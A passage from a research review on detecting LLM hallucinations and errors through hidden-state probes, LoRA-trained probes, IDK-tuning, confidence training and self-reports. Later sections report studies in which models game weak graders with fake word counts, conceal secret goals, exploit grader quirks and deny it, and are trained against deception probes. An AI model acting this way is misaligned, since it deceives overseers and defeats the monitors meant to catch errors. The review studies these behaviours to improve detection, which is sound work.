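| Test and model | Best output signal | Plain probe | LoRA probe |
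|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, Llama 8B | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| LongFact, Llama 70B | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Medical questions, 8B | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| Medical questions, 70B | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Trivia, 8B | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| Trivia, 70B | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Mathematics, 8B | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| Mathematics, 70B | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

On LongFact, changing the model added about 0.04. When the detectors wrongly flagged 10% of genuine entities, the share of invented entities they caught rose from 59% to 68% for the 8B model and from 65% to 72% for the 70B. The gain was almost as large on the medical questions, which were not used in training. This is evidence that the model had not merely learned quirks of the LongFact prompts. However, the medical answers were labelled the same way, so their labels would have the same bias against obscure details.

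The lead over the output signals is harder to interpret because Obeso and colleagues tested each signal separately. Li and colleagues describe weak baselines of this sort as a common flaw, and they found that using hidden states gave gains of at most 0.04 over a detector that combined output signals. A combined detector might close part of the gap on long answers too.

When Obeso and colleagues asked the models directly whether a particular sentence from a long answer contained a hallucination, the replies were poor detectors, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.68. Fine-tuning the models to answer this question, again with LoRA, helped only slightly.

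The near-perfect trivia scores come from an unusually easy test. The researchers had each model answer every question five times and kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. This removes borderline cases and leaves no question with both right and wrong answers to compare, so a probe that detected only how difficult a question was could score very well.

*RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) tested one of the LoRA probes for Llama 8B on other people's datasets. Its AUROC for whole answers ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 on four sets of questions, most of which came with a source document. On questions about popular facts without a document, which are closer to the probe's training data, it scored 0.72, still the best result among the twelve detectors compared.

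### The cost in changed behaviour

LoRA can improve the probe's score but make the model's writing worse. Obeso and colleagues measured this for Llama 8B. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the changed model's answers to the original's, so 50% means no change in quality. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Version | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU | AUROC |
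|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain probe, model unchanged | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, default penalty | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| LoRA, KL penalty with λ = 0.5 | 0.0046 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

The headline score of 0.894 comes from the default setting, which used a light penalty on ordinary next-token prediction instead of a KL penalty. The judge preferred that model's answers only about a third of the time. An overseer would want the version with a strong KL penalty, since it keeps nine tenths of the gain in detection with no measurable loss in quality.

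The KL divergence of 0.0046 is an average over many tokens, most of which are easy to predict, so it could hide large changes at a few important tokens. The researchers also measured it on general chat prompts, so it gives little evidence of what the model does when it is about to invent a citation.

Some changes looked like improvements. With a light penalty and the probe on the last layer, models sometimes became more cautious. For example, Llama 70B named the wrong referee for a match, as the original model had, but immediately added that it couldn't confirm this. The researchers hand-picked these few examples, and they saw the effect only with the probe on the last layer.

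An overseer could avoid the trade-off by having the original model write the answer and a changed copy read it, which takes a second pass through the text. The researchers obtained their detection scores this way, since the test answers came from the original models. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, use an arrangement that needs less computation, in which the LoRA matrices switch on only after the model has finished its answer. The matrices can then use everything the model computed but can't change the answer. To check that such a monitor reads hidden states, they added a random vector to one of them, with either a plus or a minus sign, and trained the monitor to report the sign. It succeeded, although the text contained no clue. However, such a monitor can't stop the model partway through an invented name.

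### From invented names to faulty arithmetic

A dedicated signal has to work across tasks, and most of the probes in the previous section failed to. The most surprising result is therefore that this experiment's probes, trained on names, dates and citations, also detected wrong solutions to 500 competition mathematics problems, with AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.89.

Plain probes on the unmodified models already showed most of this transfer. For the 70B model, the LoRA probe improved on the plain probe by only 0.011, and at a 10% false-positive rate it caught 65% of wrong solutions, compared with 69% for the plain probe. With 500 problems, that drop could be due to chance, but there is no good evidence that training made the larger model's signal more general. The 8B model improved more, by about 0.04, but its plain probe had done no better than semantic entropy.

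The scoring method may also have raised the result. Each solution was given the highest score of any of its tokens, so longer solutions would tend to score higher. Hard problems need longer solutions and produce more mistakes, so length alone would give some correlation with error. Length can't be the whole explanation, because token entropy, scored the same way, reached only 0.69 on the 70B model. A comparison of right and wrong solutions to the same problem, like the one that cut the result for Yuan's probe from 0.95 to about 0.65, would show how much of the result is due to difficulty.

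### Refusing to answer when the score is high

Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to prevent mistakes when models answered questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. Whenever a token scored above 0.5, the system stopped the answer and returned "I don't know". Llama 70B's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 28% to 50%.

That sounds like a success until one counts the answers. The published percentages imply these numbers for every 1,000 questions:

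| Model | Right answers without the probe | With it | Wrong answers without the probe | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 212 | 96 | 549 | 95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 11 | 81 | 11 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 55 | 29 | 240 | 47 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54 | 21 | 544 | 71 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 44 | 13 | 750 | 99 |

For Llama 70B, the system blocked 83% of wrong answers but also 55% of right ones. The researchers call this trade-off impractical. Using the score to trigger a search instead would lose fewer right answers.

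These figures also give a rough idea of how well the probe separates right from wrong answers on hard questions. If its scores form two bell curves of equal width, blocking 83% of one group and 55% of the other corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.72. The other models range from 0.66 to 0.80. Llama 70B scored 0.98 on the trivia test. Much of the difference may arise because even the 70B model gets most of the hard questions wrong, so a probe can't raise its score much by telling easy questions from hard ones.

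### Self-monitoring or fact-checking

Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe on each of the five models, then ran each model and its probe on the other models' answers. The AUROCs were usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of those for the model's own answers. Probes on larger models did better on text regardless of which model wrote it, and all the probes did worse on text written by larger models.

These probes behave much more like a fact-checker than like a self-monitor. A model that registers its own slips and guesses should have a clear advantage over other models on its own text, because the other models didn't make them. A fact-checker would work on anyone's text, improve with the reader's knowledge, and struggle when the writer knows more than the reader. The researchers likewise conclude that their probes mostly capture features of factuality that the models share.

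A model's hidden states depend only on the text so far. If it reads its own answer again after the same prompt, it computes the same hidden states as when it wrote that answer, so it has no separate memory of having written it. An outside reader lacks only the model's particular way of processing the text, including how strongly it favoured other words at each point. A second model reading the same words will process them differently.

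Researchers have looked for an advantage of this kind in several recent experiments, and it is usually small or absent. Oldfield and colleagues compared monitors on a model's original hidden states with monitors on the same model after a change to the wording, chat format or system prompt. The original states added at most 0.014 to the AUROC of the best alternative. The monitors predicted whether a hint or planted instruction had swayed the model, not whether it had made an error. The advantage was notably larger when paraphrasing the question changed the model's behaviour, so private information may matter most when that behaviour is unstable.

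*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first model's behaviour, using the same data. The second model did just as well. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) had the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 read text by Mistral 7B, then used classifiers on its hidden states to find the token where each hallucination began. The two classifiers that performed best on this task did slightly better with SmolLM2's states than with Mistral's own. However, there were only 57 such tokens, and simpler classifiers did better with Mistral's states, so the result is closer to a tie than a win for SmolLM2.

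A tie between insider and outsider can be misleading, however. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) points out that models tend to fail on the same questions. Any two of the three models tested were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. A probe on Gemma might therefore read Gemma's own uncertainty and still predict Llama's mistakes, because Llama is usually uncertain about the same things. The LoRA probes may likewise be detecting that a name is unfamiliar to the model reading it, a kind of self-monitoring that also works on text the model didn't write.

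To remove this overlap, Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, probes on the model's own states then did better in all nine comparisons, by about 5%. They had no advantage on mathematics. All the probes were much less accurate on these questions than on the full set. The probes also used only the question, before the model answered, so they predicted errors rather than detecting them.

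The control that would settle the matter for trained models combines the two designs. Researchers would take text by one model and train two detectors on it with the same labels and equally large LoRA matrices, one on the writer and one on a peer of similar ability. They would then test both on facts that only one of the two models knows, which they could establish by asking each model separately. The most telling cases are facts that the peer knows and the writer doesn't. A fact-checker inside the writer has nothing to check against there, but a self-monitor could still register a guess. Plain probes on both unchanged models would show what training added:

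effect of training on self-monitoring = (writer − peer, after training) − (writer − peer, before training)

Suppose the writer's lead in AUROC rose from 0.04 before training to 0.10 after. The effect would be 0.06, and training would have strengthened self-monitoring. If both detectors improved by the same amount, training would have taught general fact-checking. Obeso and colleagues trained their models but did not separate out the facts on which models differ. Ashuach and colleagues did separate out those facts, but their study involved no such training.

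The distinction between fact-checking and self-monitoring may not matter much to an overseer who only wants fewer invented citations. Fact-checking from hidden states is fast and takes little compute. But if the training provides nothing more, a larger outside model with a search engine could do the same job with better knowledge and without access to the writer's hidden states. When given the source documents, the outside reader in *Grounding Probes* reached an AUROC of up to 0.89 on answers by six models. Self-monitoring would be more useful where a model works through many steps without writing them down.

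### Training a model to deceive detectably

Deliberate deception is a different problem from error, but a small experiment on it gives a useful warning about the method. *Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to make Llama 3.1 8B represent deception more clearly. (The title refers to the practice of training a model against a detector, which can teach it to evade the detector.)

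The author first trained a linear probe on role-play scenarios in which the model had a reason to lie. Before any fine-tuning, the probe worked well on simple factual statements the model had to make as an honest or a dishonest person, and fairly well on another set of role-plays, but it failed on a harder scenario about insider trading. The author then fine-tuned the model on the original role-plays, using the probe's loss and a KL penalty. Without the penalty, the model quickly stopped producing coherent text.

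Fine-tuning made deception easier to detect in held-out role-plays but harder to detect in the other settings. The LoRA matrices had a rank of 64, which gives a lot of trainable parameters for a small dataset. Halving the rank to 32 kept the improvement on role-plays and recovered some, but not all, of the detection lost elsewhere.

Held-out examples from the same source are therefore a poor test of this kind of training. The model didn't just memorise examples, because it learned something that holds across all the role-plays, but this was of little use elsewhere. The author put the odds at five to one that what the model learned had nothing meaningful to do with deception.

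Obeso and colleagues had much better results on medical questions, perhaps for two reasons. They had about 25,000 answers from five models on many subjects, which leaves fewer accidental patterns to exploit. They also trained the probe and the model together, whereas the LessWrong author trained the probe first and then, it seems, left it fixed. A fixed probe forces the model to push its hidden states in one chosen direction, using whatever distinguishes the examples it has. Nobody varied these differences separately in the two experiments, so it is unclear which mattered more.

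### Training a representation can change the answers

The KL penalty is there because hidden states affect what the model writes. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, exploited this effect. They asked models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580. Seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered between 50% and 70% of these correctly, and guessing would give 50%. A linear probe on their hidden states identified the larger number at least 93% of the time.

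The researchers fine-tuned each model on the questions, with and without an auxiliary probe loss:

L = L_answer + β·L_probe

with β at 0.02. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
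| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Average | 57.3% | 91.6% | 94.8% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning. The probe loss then removed over a third of the remaining mistakes on average, although half of that average gain came from the DeepSeek version of Qwen. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got slightly worse. Judging from the percentages, the test seems to have had 1,600 questions. If so, Llama's drop is ten questions and could easily be chance.

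The probe learned which number is larger, not whether the model had made an error. The model needs to know which number is larger to answer correctly. An error signal doesn't contain the answer, so there is less reason to expect that strengthening it would make a model more accurate. The results still show that an auxiliary probe loss can change behaviour, for better or worse, even when it acts on a single layer with a small weight.

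Ridder and colleagues report a far larger change with a loss that does target hallucination. They wrote questions about Wikipedia facts too recent for their models to have learned and supplied documents, only some of which contained the answer. They then trained Llama-2-7B with two losses, one for predicting the text and one for detecting unsupported tokens through a small network attached to the middle layer. The AUROC for detecting these tokens rose from 0.79 to 0.90. The share of answers with a hallucination fell from 57% to 13%, mostly because the model learned to decline to answer when the document lacked the answer.

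As a control, they fine-tuned the same model on correct reference answers alone. Its hallucination rate fell only to 44%, and its hidden states became no easier to read. The detection loss may not account for the whole difference, because the two versions probably learned from different text. Detection training needs examples of unsupported tokens, which correct reference answers don't contain. A cleaner control would train on the same text with the detection loss switched off. The effect was also much smaller in a newer model, Qwen3-4B, whose rate fell from 5.6% to 3.6%.

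When training makes errors rarer, it also raises the share of alarms that are false, as in the earlier example with 1,000 entities.

### Giving the signal a fixed place

*Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) belongs with the probing studies because it leaves the model unchanged, although it describes moving outside knowledge about hallucinations into the model's representations. The researchers stored the hidden states of LLaMA-2-7B as it answered questions about short passages, labeled the answers automatically, and trained five kinds of probe on the stored states.

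A more ambitious step would be to reserve part of the model for the error signal. Ridder and colleagues partly do this, because their detection network has 3.7 million parameters of its own and stays attached to the model while it generates text. But their training doesn't fix how the hidden states encode the signal. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) shows how to fix the location too. Its method sets a direction for a concept before training and adds a loss that pulls the hidden states of labelled examples towards that direction. Only a small share of the examples need labels.

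The concepts in that work are unrelated to error, but the same loss would fit into the training that Obeso and colleagues used. They learned w during training, whereas an anchored version would set w in advance and train the model to use it. An overseer would then know which direction to read without fitting a new probe. The LessWrong experiment, which also trained a model towards a direction chosen beforehand, suggests that this could make overfitting worse unless the examples are varied. Anchoring also doesn't improve the labels, so if they partly mark obscurity, the reserved direction will too.

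## Experiments that train models to report errors, and the effect on hidden states

The experiments in the previous section trained a model's hidden states to mark errors. Other researchers instead train the model's output to include warnings of possible errors. This is simpler for an overseer, who only has to read the text. The training also changes the weights that produce the hidden states, so it might make the internal error signal clearer.

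Better reports alone don't prove that it does. Leaving lucky guesses aside,

share of errors reported = share marked internally × share of marked errors that the model reports

Suppose a model's hidden states mark 80% of its errors, but the model reports only half of those, or 40% of all its errors. If training raises the share of all errors it reports to 72%, the model may just be reporting 90% of the errors its hidden states already marked. To learn whether the internal signal improved, researchers have to fit probes before and after training, and few have done so.

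### A token for "I don't know"

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added a token, [IDK], to the vocabulary of several language models and then continued their ordinary training on a large collection of text. Their method, IDK-tuning, needs no labelled questions, because the text itself supplies the correct next token, called the gold token. Whenever the model's top choice is wrong, the training target moves some probability from the gold token to the IDK token. The amount is

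λ = Π·(1 − p_gold / p_top)

where p_gold and p_top are the model's probabilities for the gold token and for its top choice, and Π is a cap that the researchers set at 0.5. If the gold token has a probability of 0.2 and a wrong token leads with 0.5, then λ = 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3. The target becomes 0.7 for the gold token and 0.3 for [IDK], and the loss is

L = −(1 − λ)·ln p_gold − λ·ln p_IDK

When the model's top choice is right, λ is 0 and the loss includes the term −ln(1 − p_IDK), which penalises any probability on the [IDK] token. Without this penalty and the cap, training collapsed and the model put most of its probability on [IDK] everywhere.

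The factor λ, which Cohen and colleagues call an uncertainty factor, measures how far the model is from the right answer, not how unsure it is. It is 0.49 when a confident model gives a wrong token a probability of 0.9 and the gold token 0.01, but only 0.10 when an unsure model gives its top choice 0.05 and the gold token 0.04. The training therefore pushes hardest for [IDK] on confident errors, which the model is least able to recognise.

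The largest model they tuned was Mistral-7B. They trained it on a billion tokens and then had it complete factual sentences from five datasets. In the table, precision is the share of attempted answers that were correct, and recall is the share of all questions answered correctly. All figures are averages over the five datasets, calculated from the published results.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions |
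|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.5% | 50.5% | 495 |
| Threshold on token probability | 68.0% | 39.7% | 179 |
| Semantic entropy | 73.1% | 44.3% | 156 |
| IDK-tuning | 76.4% | 44.6% | 135 |

For every 1,000 questions, IDK-tuning removed about 360 wrong answers and about 60 right ones. A control model trained on the same text with the ordinary loss did no better than the original, so the extra text doesn't explain the improvement. The tuned model did only slightly better than semantic entropy, but it needs just one answer per question. The loss of right answers was uneven, with recall unchanged on TriviaQA but down from 35.5% to 20.5% on PopQA.

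The researchers also read 200 of the tuned model's remaining mistakes. In 68.5% of them, the original model had given the same wrong answer. Many of these may be firmly held false beliefs, in which case the model would have had nothing to report.

Training failed in the two smallest models, which have 70 million and 160 million parameters. Before training, these models gave the new token a probability so small that the computer rounded it to zero. The loss contains −ln p_IDK, which grows without limit as p_IDK approaches zero, so the first updates were enormous. The models' predictions flattened towards equal probabilities for every token, and at the worst point the 160-million model got none right. Both models recovered only partly. A 410-million model started with a probability below 5 × 10⁻⁹, which was large enough to avoid the problem. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a better starting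 value for the token could prevent the failure. It looks like a numerical problem, so it is not evidence that small models have no uncertainty to express.

The 2024 paper did not measure hidden states, but IDK-tuning acts on them directly. To score each possible next token, a model multiplies its last hidden state by that token's weights. The weights for [IDK] therefore work much like a linear probe on the last layer, and IDK-tuning trains them together with the rest of the model. The main difference from an auxiliary probe loss is that the [IDK] score competes with the scores of all the other tokens. An overseer with access to the token probabilities could read the probability of [IDK] at every step, even when the model outputs a different token.

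### A separate direction for each dataset

In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) examined the hidden states of nine models, including the IDK-tuned Mistral, on 16 datasets covering facts, common sense, school science, mathematics word problems and programming. For each dataset and layer, they trained a linear probe to predict from the question whether the model's answer would be right, so the probes predict errors before the model answers rather than detecting them afterwards.

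Most probes worked on the dataset they were trained on but performed at about chance on the others. The directions they used were nearly at right angles to each other. The clearest exception was mathematics, where a probe trained on any of three sets of word problems also worked on the other two. Probes for factual questions sometimes transferred as well. Cohen and colleagues conclude that models learn several kinds of uncertainty instead of one, and suggest that the inconsistency between them may contribute to hallucinations.

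The right angles between the probes are weaker evidence for this than they look. The hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 numbers, and in that many dimensions even two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.016 (1 would mean the same direction). A probe trained on few examples learns a noisy direction, so even two probes trained on separate halves of the same dataset might point in very different directions. Measuring the angle between two such probes would show how much of the separation comes from real differences between datasets. The probes' failure to transfer is better evidence, and it agrees with what Cho and colleagues found on TruthfulQA and HaluEval.

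The researchers also asked the models directly whether they knew each answer. The accuracy of these self-assessments correlated with the accuracy of the probes at 0.38 to 0.45. The description suggests that each data point is one dataset. If so, there are only 16 points, which is too few to rule out chance for correlations of this size.

### Testing whether tuning strengthens the signal

The 2025 paper also compares models before and after IDK-tuning and instruction-tuning (training a model to follow requests). Cohen and colleagues report that both strengthen the uncertainty signal, make it peak in earlier layers and help probes transfer between datasets. If so, teaching a model to express doubt would leave a cleaner signal inside it.

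Their own scores give this little support. The table averages the accuracy of the best layer's probe over the 16 datasets.

| Model and training | Before | After | Datasets up / down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, IDK-tuning | 0.689 | 0.673 | 7 / 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuning | 0.687 | 0.725 | 11 / 5 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuning | 0.723 | 0.720 | 7 / 9 |

After IDK-tuning, the average was slightly lower, but chance could easily explain the difference. Instruction-tuning seems to have helped Llama, but about three fifths of the gain came from two sets of math problems, and Qwen did not improve.

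These scores are also noisy. The paper omits error bars on the grounds that statistical error is negligible with so many models and datasets. Yet eight of its 144 scores are exactly 0.750, which suggests some test sets had only a few dozen questions. Choosing the best of 32 or more layers would also inflate such scores if the choice was based on the same test questions.

The claim of a stronger signal comes from graphs that average each layer's probe scores over all the datasets. That average can rise even if the best score on each dataset doesn't. For example, the best layers for different datasets might move closer together, so that each of them scores better on average. This would help an overseer who monitors a single layer, but the model would hold no more information about its errors than before.

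One graph shows that IDK-tuning greatly raised the precision of first-layer probes (the share of their warnings that were correct), but precision rises whenever errors become more common. The paper's formula counts any output other than the reference answer as wrong, which would include [IDK]. A model that often outputs [IDK] would therefore be counted as wrong more often, and a probe would show higher precision even if it had learned nothing new.

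The evidence on transfer is even weaker. The paper claims an improvement for both methods but illustrates it only with the instruction-tuned Llama. It also compares layer 15 of that model with layer 26 of the original. Since the paper finds that middle layers are the most informative, the choice of layer could explain the difference.

IDK-tuning therefore changed Mistral's answers a great deal but did not detectably change how well a linear probe could predict its errors. The two papers used different questions, so the comparison is rough. The result is consistent with the model having learned to report more of the errors that its hidden states already encoded.

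### Making stated confidence match internal evidence

A model's stated confidence usually predicts its errors less well than a probe on its hidden states does. Cacioli (2026) tried to close this gap in the small model Gemma 3 4B in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. Before training, the model claimed near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, and its stated confidence predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.554. The best probe reached 0.837.

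Cacioli published the plan in advance, including rules for when to stop. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. Cacioli converted the number of correct answers to each question into a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten, then used LoRA to fine-tune the model to give its most common answer followed by that target. To avoid teaching false answers, the plan excluded questions where the most common answer was wrong. As a result, nearly all of the 1,107 remaining questions had a high target, and the model learned to claim high confidence every time. On new questions, the AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy dropped from 57.2% to 49.6%, which met the plan's rules for stopping.

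Cacioli then put the 893 excluded questions back, which was not part of the plan, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled targets scored 0.501, so the gain came from the targets. However, the model rated almost every answer either 5% or 95%, about equally often. Treating a 5% rating as an alarm would flag 77% of wrong answers and 22% of right ones. An overseer who could accept false alarms on only 10% of right answers could not adjust the threshold to meet that limit. Accuracy fell to 49.7%, almost exactly as in the first attempt, so the false answers in the second training set were probably not the cause.

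The effect carried over only weakly to MMLU, where the AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. The model's MMLU accuracy rose from 54% to 77%, but that gain is hard to interpret because the fine-tuned model wrote its answers in a different format, and the control model gave a readable answer to only 66 of 498 questions.

Cacioli fitted probes only to the original model, so we can't tell from this study how training affected the hidden states. The trained model's reports still scored below the best probe on the original model, though the two models gave different answers. The result could be explained without a new internal signal. It also comes from one small model and an unplanned analysis, so it needs repeating.

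*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) also describes its method as teaching models to express confidence, but that confidence is a number from a linear probe on the last layer, so the method closely resembles the LoRA probes in the previous section. In the first of two training stages, the probe and LoRA matrices learn to predict, from the question alone, how consistently the model will answer it, using over 560,000 questions with 20 sampled answers each. In the second, they learn from only 1,000 questions with labels for whether the answers were right.

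For Qwen2.5-7B, this method gave an average AUROC of 0.844 on the five datasets used in training, compared with 0.734 when training on the 1,000 labels alone and 0.865 when using labels for all the questions. Training only the probe, with the model fixed, did worse. These results are among the few direct signs that such training makes hidden states more informative, but the loss acted on those states, not on the model's written output.

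The first stage also shows the weakness of learning from a model's own consistency. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of multi-step questions, consistency predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.55, so the model must often have repeated wrong answers. A probe trained only on consistency did no better. Training on the 1,000 correctness labels raised the AUROC to 0.82, perhaps by teaching the probe which types of question the model tends to get wrong.

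*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, July 2026) leaves the language model unchanged. Kale first trained a probe to predict whether an answer was correct from the model's hidden states after it had answered. Kale then trained a second predictor to reproduce the probe's scores from hidden states before the answer. The table shows average AUROCs for five open models.

| Type of question | Ordinary probe before the answer | Distilled predictor before the answer | Probe after the answer |
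|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

On these averages, the distilled predictor closed between half and three quarters of the gap. (Kale's own estimates range from 32% to 66%, possibly because they average across models differently.) The predictor reads the same hidden states as the ordinary probe, so its advantage must come from better training targets. If a model has a 60% chance of getting a question right, the label is still either 0 or 1, depending partly on luck. The later probe might score the same answer at 0.6, which is easier to learn from. The predictor did much worse when it moved between domains, such as from facts to mathematics. The method also doesn't change the model, so the model's stated confidence stays as unreliable as before.

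### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that keeps the report separate from the answer. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, a system message asks it for a confession. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model grades the confession only for honesty. This grade doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats on a task and then confesses keeps the reward for its answer and is also rewarded for honesty.

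Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why honest confessions should earn more reward than lies even if the grader is easy to fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Cheating then earns more reward on average. Lying in the confession might also work half the time, but the model can instead point to the trick it used, which is easy to check. Honesty earns more reward as long as an honest confession convinces the grader more than half the time.

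OpenAI tested this by training a model to write sentences with set numbers of words, using a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to add false word counts such as "(12)" after its sentences, which fooled the grader. Over the same period its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all of the failures.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. Going by OpenAI's wording, this is a share of all cases, so the share of violations missed would be higher. If the model had broken instructions 40% of the time, it would have hidden or overlooked 11% of its violations. In a later comparison by Barak and colleagues, training mostly helped in cases where the model had misbehaved, because the untrained model already made few false confessions. Confessions seemed to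 get worse on one test of deliberate underperformance, but many of these cases were borderline, with the model admitting that it gave wrong answers but not why.

The most important finding for accidental errors is that almost all the missed violations occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not detect its own mistake. A confabulated court ruling is an example of the second case, so confessions are weakest where an internal error signal would be most valuable. The training won't necessarily fix this, since the grader has no verified labels. If neither the model nor the grader detects that a ruling is invented, a confession that claims full compliance can earn a high reward.

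OpenAI reports no measurements of hidden states, so "did not realise" is a judgement about the model's behaviour. The typists who trusted the screen also seemed not to realise they had made errors, but their fingers slowed down. Running a probe on the missed violations would separate those with an internal signal that the confession left out from those with no signal. More training on confessions could help with the first group but probably not with the second.

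While the model writes a confession, it can still draw on the hidden states from its answer. Barak and colleagues don't yet know how much this helps, and propose comparing a model's confessions about its own answers with its confessions about another model's. This control is much like the comparison between writer and peer in the previous section.

### Admitting mistakes made on purpose

Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In half of them the model gave a false answer to a school-level question, and in all of them it then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct. Their aim was to catch deception. In later tests the model received secret goals along with instructions to conceal them, and it admitted having them so reliably that detection rose from an F1 score of 0 to 0.98. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.)

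Their control experiments are more relevant to accidental errors. They collected very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong ten times out of ten, usually with the same wrong answer, so that it seemed to believe a falsehood. One version of the training taught the model to accurately call these answers false, and another taught it to call them true, in line with its apparent belief. The accurate version mostly failed to make the model more honest about its secret goals, while the version that matched its apparent beliefs restored much of the effect.

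This result suggests a problem with training on an answer key. When a label contradicts what the model believes, the model can't produce it by consulting its own state and has to learn it some other way, perhaps from the topic. An admission that matches the answer key can therefore be a poor example of self-reporting. Labels for internal signals may have the same problem. However, an overseer still needs the answer key to know whether a citation is real.

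The study did not measure hidden states, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service gives outside researchers no access to them. Li, Phuong and Tan suggest studying changes in activations in future work. As a side effect, the training reduced how often the model followed the system's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, from 72% to 61% of the time.

### A second persona that reviews the answer

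In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) put the error reporter in a set of LoRA matrices that stay off while the model answers. The matrices then switch on, and the model, now with an "honest persona", writes a review that ends in PASS or FAIL. Developers can make this persona as suspicious as they like because it can't affect the answer.

The main test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that had learned to exploit made-up quirks of its grading system and to deny doing so. Half of the test answers contained such behaviour. The persona was right about 96% of all the answers, while an unmodified Llama reading the same answers was right about 72%. Because the quirks are fictional, an outside reader could notice odd behaviour but couldn't know its purpose, whereas the persona often named the quirk. This is good evidence that a report can bring out knowledge stored in the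 model.

In experiments with smaller models, the persona was accurate on most kinds of misbehaviour left out of its training. But its accuracy was very poor on fabricated statistics, the problem closest to confabulation, unless its training included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that other misbehaviour involves knowingly acting against the user, while a model may invent a figure without representing it as false. To detect this, the persona would have to learn to distinguish recalled figures from invented ones.

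It is less clear how far the persona relies on hidden states from the original answer. In one variant, the LoRA matrices also stay off while the persona reads the conversation, so it works from exactly the hidden states that produced the answer. Accuracy on the main test was 85% to 87% in this variant, compared with 96% when the matrices were active throughout and the persona in effect reread the conversation with altered hidden states.

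Another test tried to separate self-knowledge from surface clues. The researchers paired answers with the wrong system prompts and measured how much this lowered the accuracy of a persona in Gemma. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points when the persona had trained on Gemma's answers and judged more of them, and by 4.5 points when it had trained on and judged Qwen's. The researchers attribute the 4.7-point difference to the model's knowledge of its own reasoning. But the two sets of answers may differ in other ways, so this is a rough estimate at best.

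The researchers used hidden states in one comparison, on Qwen3-14B. Linear probes were right 81% of the time on kinds of misbehaviour they had not trained on, compared with 91% for the persona. A LoRA probe would have been a fairer comparison, because a linear probe uses only one direction in the hidden states, while the persona could change the model's processing at many points. The researchers did not fit probes before and after the persona's training, so the study doesn't show whether that training made misbehaviour easier to detect from the hidden states.

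In *Split Personality Training*, a longer research report on the same project, Dietz adds that the written reviews were often better than the verdicts. In many cases the persona accurately described the trick the model had used, then argued that it was legitimate and wrote PASS. Dietz also proposes an untested hybrid that would reserve a few neurons for the persona. These neurons could gather information while the model answers, without affecting the answer. They would be a natural place for a dedicated error signal.

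### Reports and internal signals compared

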